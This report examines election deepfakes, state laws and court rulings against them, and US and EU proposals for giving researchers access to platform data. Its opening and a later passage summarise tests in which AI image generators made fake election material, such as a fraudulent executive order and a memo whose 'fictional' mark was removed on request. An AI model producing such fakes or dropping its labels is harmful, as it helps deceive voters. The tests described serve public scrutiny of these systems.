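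In October the center tested six image generators again. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, reported that only one company had made real improvements. ChatGPT now produced cartoons when asked for scenes of election fraud. Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled.

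A chatbot that calls a fake image real helps whoever made the fake. Specialized detection software often calls real images fake, which is the mistake the liar's dividend depends on. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five such tools for NewsGuard and found that they labeled authentic images AI-generated 13% of the time. One tool mislabeled 40% of them. A politician who wants to deny a real photograph could try several tools and publish a result that labels it AI-generated.

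This research supports Persily's view that warnings can make people distrust genuine footage, but not his stronger claim that panic did more harm than deepfakes, because no study has measured both in the same election. The Brennan Center's tests count somewhat against him because they show that anyone can now produce a convincing fake, and that voters who ask a chatbot about it will often get a wrong answer.

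### Should law restrict election deepfakes?

Congress has left election deepfakes to the states. It passed a law in 2025 against publishing sexually explicit images without consent, including AI-made ones, but neither chamber had considered a bill on other AI-generated images, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag*. By late 2025, the advocacy group Public Citizen had counted 28 states with laws on deepfakes in elections. Most of these states allow labeled deepfakes. Minnesota and Texas prohibit some deepfakes close to an election.

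In 2024, California passed two of the broadest laws on deceptive election content. One barred people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made or altered content about candidates, election officials or voting equipment in the months around an election, and required labels on parody. The other required large platforms to remove or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had used a cloned voice in a parody of a Harris campaign advertisement, challenged both laws. The platform X and the satirical site The Babylon Bee later brought their own challenges.

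A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the first law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel." The law's rules on type size would have made the label on Kohls's video fill the screen. In August 2025 Mendez struck down the first law for violating the First Amendment and the platform law for conflicting with Section 230.

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's law, joined by Mary Franson, a state legislator. In January 2025 another federal judge, Laura Provinzino, refused to block the law while the case continued. She found that it did not cover Kohls's labeled parodies and that Franson had waited too long to sue. She did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment.

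Supporters of narrower laws distinguish lies about politics from lies about voting. Courts are reluctant to let a government decide whether an attack on a candidate is fair. A fake video of a closed polling place is easier to regulate, because officials can check whether the place was open and the lie may keep someone from voting. The US Supreme Court remarked in a 2018 case, *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky*, that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Panditharatne and colleagues propose a ban limited to deepfakes with a strong potential to suppress votes. It would apply only in the 60 days before an election and only to people who spread the deepfakes knowingly and intentionally.

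For most other political deepfakes, they prefer disclosure. They would require a label if the altered content would give a reasonable viewer a significantly different understanding of what someone said or did. That test would cover a fake speech by a candidate but not an AI-made sunset used as a backdrop. They would also have campaigns label their chatbots as artificial.

Requiring disclosure burdens speech less than a ban does, but it is hard to enforce. Some companies had not complied with California's AI Transparency Act after it took effect, and several platforms lacked the detection tools it requires, according to an investigation described by Compliance Week. Labels can also be easy to remove. In the Brennan Center's first tests, one version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a mark identifying it as fictional, but a faster version removed the mark on request.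 OpenAI has since fixed this.

The California rulings fit Persily's general warning about overreaction. He has not said what he thinks of narrower laws, so the rulings neither support nor weaken his view of them. He also doubted that labels and watermarks could work quickly enough to matter, and the first months of California's labeling law support that doubt.

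## Giving researchers access to platform data

Persily thinks every other social media policy depends on giving researchers access to platform data, because lawmakers can't sensibly regulate harms that nobody outside the companies can measure. Critics and defenders of platforms disagree about how much harmful content the average user sees, and only the companies have the data that could settle this. Persily first tried to get that data by agreement.

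### Social Science One

In 2018 Persily and Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, founded Social Science One to give academics access to Facebook's data. They worked out the plan within days of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The difficulty, they wrote in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (2019), was that companies gave full access to their data only to employees and consultants, who were not free to publish, and would not give it to outside academics who kept that freedom.

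Their solution was to divide the work between two groups. A few senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, look inside the company and give up the right to publish what they learned. They would choose the research questions, vouch for the data and tell the public if Facebook broke its promises. Other academics would compete for access to the data and publish without the company's approval. Eight foundations with differing politics, including the Charles Koch Foundation and the Omidyar Network, paid for the research so that Facebook's money could not influence it. Levi and Rajala (2020), in *Alternatives to Social Science One*, thought the model was reasonable for highly sensitive data about individuals, but perhaps not for all other data.

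The founders expected to have data in two months, but it took twenty. In February 2020, King and Persily announced the dataset in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*. It covered 38 million web links, each shared publicly on Facebook more than 100 times, and recorded what types of people had viewed each link, liked it, or shared it without opening it. No internet company had given academics this kind of data on what people saw before.

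Most of the delay came from a dispute over privacy law. Within weeks of the launch, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, complained to American and European regulators that the project violated users' privacy. Facebook sometimes argued that European law and its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred researchers from studying records of individual users, even with identifying details removed. King and Persily disagreed, but conceded that Facebook, not they, had paid a $5 billion fine after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

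The two sides settled on differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to the figures and withholds some of them, so that nobody can work out what one person did. Noise that shifts a count by about 30 hardly matters if 5,000 people viewed a link, but it can hide the true number if only 20 did. King and Persily compared the result to working with a large sample instead of the full data, and acknowledged that some valid questions about small groups would be impossible to answer.

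The data also contained a serious error. Persily (2022) told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Professor Nathaniel Persily* that the dataset had left out about a third of the US population. The missing people were users Facebook had not assigned a political leaning, probably including many moderates, so a study of polarization could have made Facebook's users look more divided than they were. Facebook corrected the data within a month, but some researchers had by then published papers based on it. The senior academics were supposed to vouch for the data, but by Persily's account Facebook's own data scientists found the mistake.

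Persily had already resigned as co-chair in 2020 "after years of frustration", as he put it in a *Washington Post* essay excerpted in Election Law Blog's *Nate Persily in WaPo opinion*. Close to a hundred researchers had used the project's data by 2022, but he concluded that companies would always see more drawbacks than benefits in sharing data until a law required it. When he and King released the dataset, they had already urged regulators to consider a mandate.

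In May 2022 Persily credited Twitter with sharing data with academics. Elon Musk bought the company that October, and by December Senator Chris Coons was calling it a "cautionary tale" of how quickly a company's approach to transparency can change, according to Lima in *Tech companies may have to cough up research data under this bill*.

### Persily's draft act

Persily dated his model bill September 28, 2021, a week before Congress heard from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had leaked the company's internal research. In *A Proposal for Researcher Access to Platform Data*, which explains the reasoning behind the bill, he argued that any such law should let researchers the company has not chosen study the same data as its own analysts, in a secure setting. He expected companies to behave better once they knew that outsiders were watching, and considered this the most important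 benefit. Social Science One did not test that prediction.

Persily's bill, the *Platform Transparency and Accountability Act*, would cover platforms with more than 40 million monthly users in the United States, a threshold he set low enough to include TikTok. Only researchers affiliated with universities could apply. A new division of the FTC would approve them and their projects, and could ask the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of American science, to help evaluate proposals.

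Approved researchers could study what users saw and did, any information the platform sells to advertisers, and the figures behind its public reports. The platform would also have to explain how it collected and processed the data, which might help researchers notice an omission like the missing third of Americans.

Under the draft, the data would stay encrypted and in a form that could not reasonably identify anyone. Researchers would work in a monitored environment and submit each paper to the platform and the FTC 20 business days before publication. The platform would have 10 business days to object, but only if the paper exposed personal information or otherwise broke the law, so it could not block a paper merely because it disliked the findings. Persily later told the Senate that platforms had sometimes required a review before publication when they gave individual academics access.

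A platform that followed the rules would be immune from lawsuits over releasing the data, but not over what the researchers discovered. If researchers showed that a platform had knowingly promoted a fraud, the fraud's victims could still sue. University researchers who scraped data, meaning they collected what was visible on a platform's pages, would also be immune, even without an approved project.

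Under Persily's draft, a platform that broke the rules could face a court order and a fine of up to $10,000 per violation. He put the amount in brackets, as drafters do with figures still open to negotiation. Such a fine would matter little to a company that had survived a $5 billion one, unless a court counted a great many violations. Researchers who intentionally broke the privacy rules could face criminal prosecution. Persily's essay called for their universities to be liable too, but the draft's enforcement section names only the researchers.

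### How PATA changed the draft

Coons, a Democrat, and Rob Portman, a Republican, released PATA as a discussion draft in December 2021 and introduced a revised version a year later. A summary from the Office of Senator Chris Coons covers the draft, and the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2023) contains the later text.

| | Persily's draft act (September 2021) | PATA discussion draft (December 2021) | PATA (June 2023) |
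|---|---|---|---|
| US monthly users needed for coverage | Over 40 million | 25 million | 50 million |
| Eligible researchers | University-affiliated | University-affiliated | Affiliated with a US university or nonprofit |
| Project review | New FTC division, with optional NSF help | NSF, with a new FTC office handling privacy | NSF, with the FTC handling privacy |
| Review of papers before publication | Platform and FTC | Platform and FTC | FTC |
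| Penalties for platforms | Up to $10,000 per violation | Up to $10,000 per violation, and possible loss of Section 230 protection | Existing FTC penalties for unfair or deceptive practices |

The senators added the Section 230 penalty, which was not in Persily's draft. A platform that refused to provide required data would have lost its Section 230 protection in lawsuits where the refusal had significantly contributed to the plaintiff's injury. Plaintiffs would have struggled to prove that connection. Lima reported that the December 2022 bill still included a Section 230 threat, but according to Perrino's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate* (2023), the sponsors had dropped it by June 2023.

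The senators also added extensive public disclosure requirements. The 2023 text would have the FTC require a searchable archive of posts that had at least 10,000 viewers or came from accounts with a large following. Platforms would also publish representative samples of public posts, including one weighted by how often users saw each post, which would show how common false or hateful posts are in what people view. Other rules would cover advertisements, ranking algorithms and content moderation. Persily endorsed this wider approach in his testimony, though he said the bill still needed refinement.

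Coons and Bill Cassidy, a Republican, introduced the current version, S. 3292, on December 1, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, 2025). A second Republican, David McCormick, joined them in January 2026. The legislative tracker PRIA lists no votes on the bill in its summary, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

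According to PRIA, S. 3292 keeps the 50 million threshold, the NSF and FTC procedure and the disclosure rules. The bill also appears to narrow the protection for scraping by excluding genetic data and intimate images that the collector knows to be nonconsensual. It does not change Section 230, according to a summary by ModernAction.

### Asking who saw a deepfake

Suppose a university team wants to know how many people saw a fake video of a Senate candidate on a large platform, and who they were. Under the 2023 text, which S. 3292 appears to follow closely, the team would start with the public archive. If a post containing the video reached 10,000 people, the archive should show the post's reach and whether the platform's algorithm recommended it.

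The archive would not show the audience's age or politics, and it might miss smaller posts of the same video. For those details, the team would need an approved project:

1. The team gets clearance from its university's ethics board, or shows that it doesn't need any. It then applies to the NSF, naming its researchers. The project must be noncommercial and in the public interest.
2. The NSF judges the scientific merit and, in consultation with the FTC, decides what data the team needs. It might approve counts of viewers by age group, region and date for every copy the platform can find.
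3. The FTC examines the privacy risks and sets safeguards, such as a secure computer environment and a log of every keystroke. The team must show that it can comply.
4. The platform can comment and appeal to the two agencies. It might argue that it doesn't have the data or that the safeguards are too weak.
5. If the approval stands, the platform must provide access. If it holds data back, the team or its university can ask a federal court to order it to comply.
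6. The FTC checks the finished paper for personal information and trade secrets, and the team publishes.

The team might learn that the platform showed the video to 400,000 accounts, mostly of people over 50, and that two-thirds of the views came after television news reported on it. This result would bear directly on Persily's claim that alarm about fakes spreads them further than their makers can, but it would not show whether anyone believed the video or changed their vote.

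The answer would also be incomplete, because PATA excludes private messages and the team could not count people who received the video in one. The 2023 text gives the agencies no deadline for deciding an application, and the findings might come long after the election, so the procedure is better suited to studying deepfakes than to stopping one.

### Objections

Opponents of mandatory access worry first about users' privacy, since the Cambridge Analytica scandal began with an academic. Persily replies that the companies' employees already analyze this information, and the question is whether they should be the only ones. He wanted researchers to study only groups, and to face criminal punishment if they tried to identify anyone. PATA also excludes private messages, biometric information and precise locations. Stronger protection limits what researchers can learn, however. The noise added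 to Facebook's data to protect users would make it hard to study a deepfake aimed at a few hundred voters.

A research program could also give the government a new way to watch citizens. Persily wanted the data to stay with the companies, because a government-run research site might one day become a "honey pot" for intelligence and law enforcement. The 2023 text goes further and forbids government bodies to seek the data from researchers, though they could still get it from the platform with a warrant, as they can now.

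Government influence over research is harder to rule out. Federal agencies would decide which projects go ahead, and an administration might prefer not to learn how its own supporters spread false claims. PATA forbids rejecting an application because of a researcher's political affiliation. But it bars courts from reviewing the agencies' decisions on applications, so a team that suspected political bias would have little recourse.

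The First Amendment is probably the most serious legal obstacle, since it limits the government's power to force companies to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and moderate hate speech and disinformation. PATA's required reports on content moderation might face the same challenge. Confidential access for researchers seems easier to defend, because the platform would hand over records without having to describe its policies in public. Persily bases his draft on Congress's power over interstate commerce and doesn't directly answer the compelled-speech objection there or in his testimony. PATA's main precautions are trade-secret protection and a clause meant to preserve the rest of the law if a court strikes down one part.

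Critics can also object to who qualifies for access. Persily's draft excludes news organizations and think tanks because he feared that political operatives would call themselves researchers to get the data, though he acknowledged that several of these organizations had done foundational work. Universities are easy to identify, have ethics boards and can sign contracts that make them answerable for their staff. He suggested that Congress could create a separate system for journalists and think tanks. PATA admits researchers at nonprofits and protects journalists who scrape public information, but reporters at commercial newspapers cannot apply for internal data.

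### The European law

Persily told the senators in 2022 that "if the United States does not act, Europe will." Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act now gives approved researchers a right to internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The detailed rules took effect on October 29, 2025.

Under Article 40, researchers apply to a national regulator, and their work must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include threats to elections. PATA would require only that a project serve the public interest and study activity on a platform, so it would allow a wider range of questions. Under both, a platform can object if it lacks the data or if sharing them would endanger security. Article 40 also allows some researchers, including those at nonprofits, to study publicly accessible data without going through the regulator.

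European penalties can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, far more than those in Persily's draft. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine shows that Europe will enforce the law, though a large platform may resist it for years.

### Why he wants platforms to differ

Persily does not want the government to use this data to impose one set of speech rules. In his testimony he described platforms as private spaces that rank some kinds of speech above others by design, and rejected the popular description of them as the global public square. He thinks the internet as a whole is closer to a public square. He hopes that platforms will differ in their algorithms and moderation rules so that users can "vote with their clicks", choosing a service with strict rules against abuse or one with few restrictions.

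This kind of choice depends on transparency, because a user can't compare two platforms' rules without knowing how each enforces them. It also depends on competition, so Persily wanted to limit the disclosure duties to the largest companies and spare new rivals the expense. Even so, people who dislike a platform's rules may stay because their friends are there.

He also thought transparency could attract both parties. Democrats who worry about disinformation and Republicans who suspect censorship need much of the same evidence. Persily did not expect that evidence to always support the platforms' critics. He told the senators that, in most academic studies, people sought out harmful content more often than algorithms pushed it on them. He suggested that Congress pass a data access law together with privacy legislation, and did not present data access as a substitute for other laws.

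### Do the bills reach AI chatbots?

PATA's definition of a platform probably leaves out stand-alone chatbots such as ChatGPT. Under the 2023 text, a platform must primarily be a place where users interact with content from other users and where the company shows them ads. People use a chatbot mainly to get answers from the system. Search engines would fall outside the definition for the same reason, although Persily had wanted to cover search companies.

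PATA is less clear about chatbots built into social networks. The network would be covered, and the exclusion for private messages applies only to messages "between users". A conversation with a chatbot may not count as one, so the NSF might be able to approve research on it. Because people can reveal as much to a chatbot as to a friend, Congress would need to decide whether the exclusion applies before researchers asked for such records. Researchers could study AI-made videos posted on a covered platform as they would any other post.

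Persily's draft is looser. It covers large "consumer-facing" online businesses that meet the FTC's criteria, and its list of examples is open-ended, so a regulator might try to include an AI company. But the draft defines a user as someone who uses a social media platform or online marketplace, which suggests Persily did not have chatbots in mind. He wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

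His draft, the essay that accompanied it and his 2022 testimony do not propose giving researchers access to AI companies' data. His later slides on AI and elections recommend auditing AI systems and disclosing their political uses, which would require less of the companies than sharing data. Auditors can test a chatbot's answers from outside, but only the company knows how many voters asked it about an election and what it told them.
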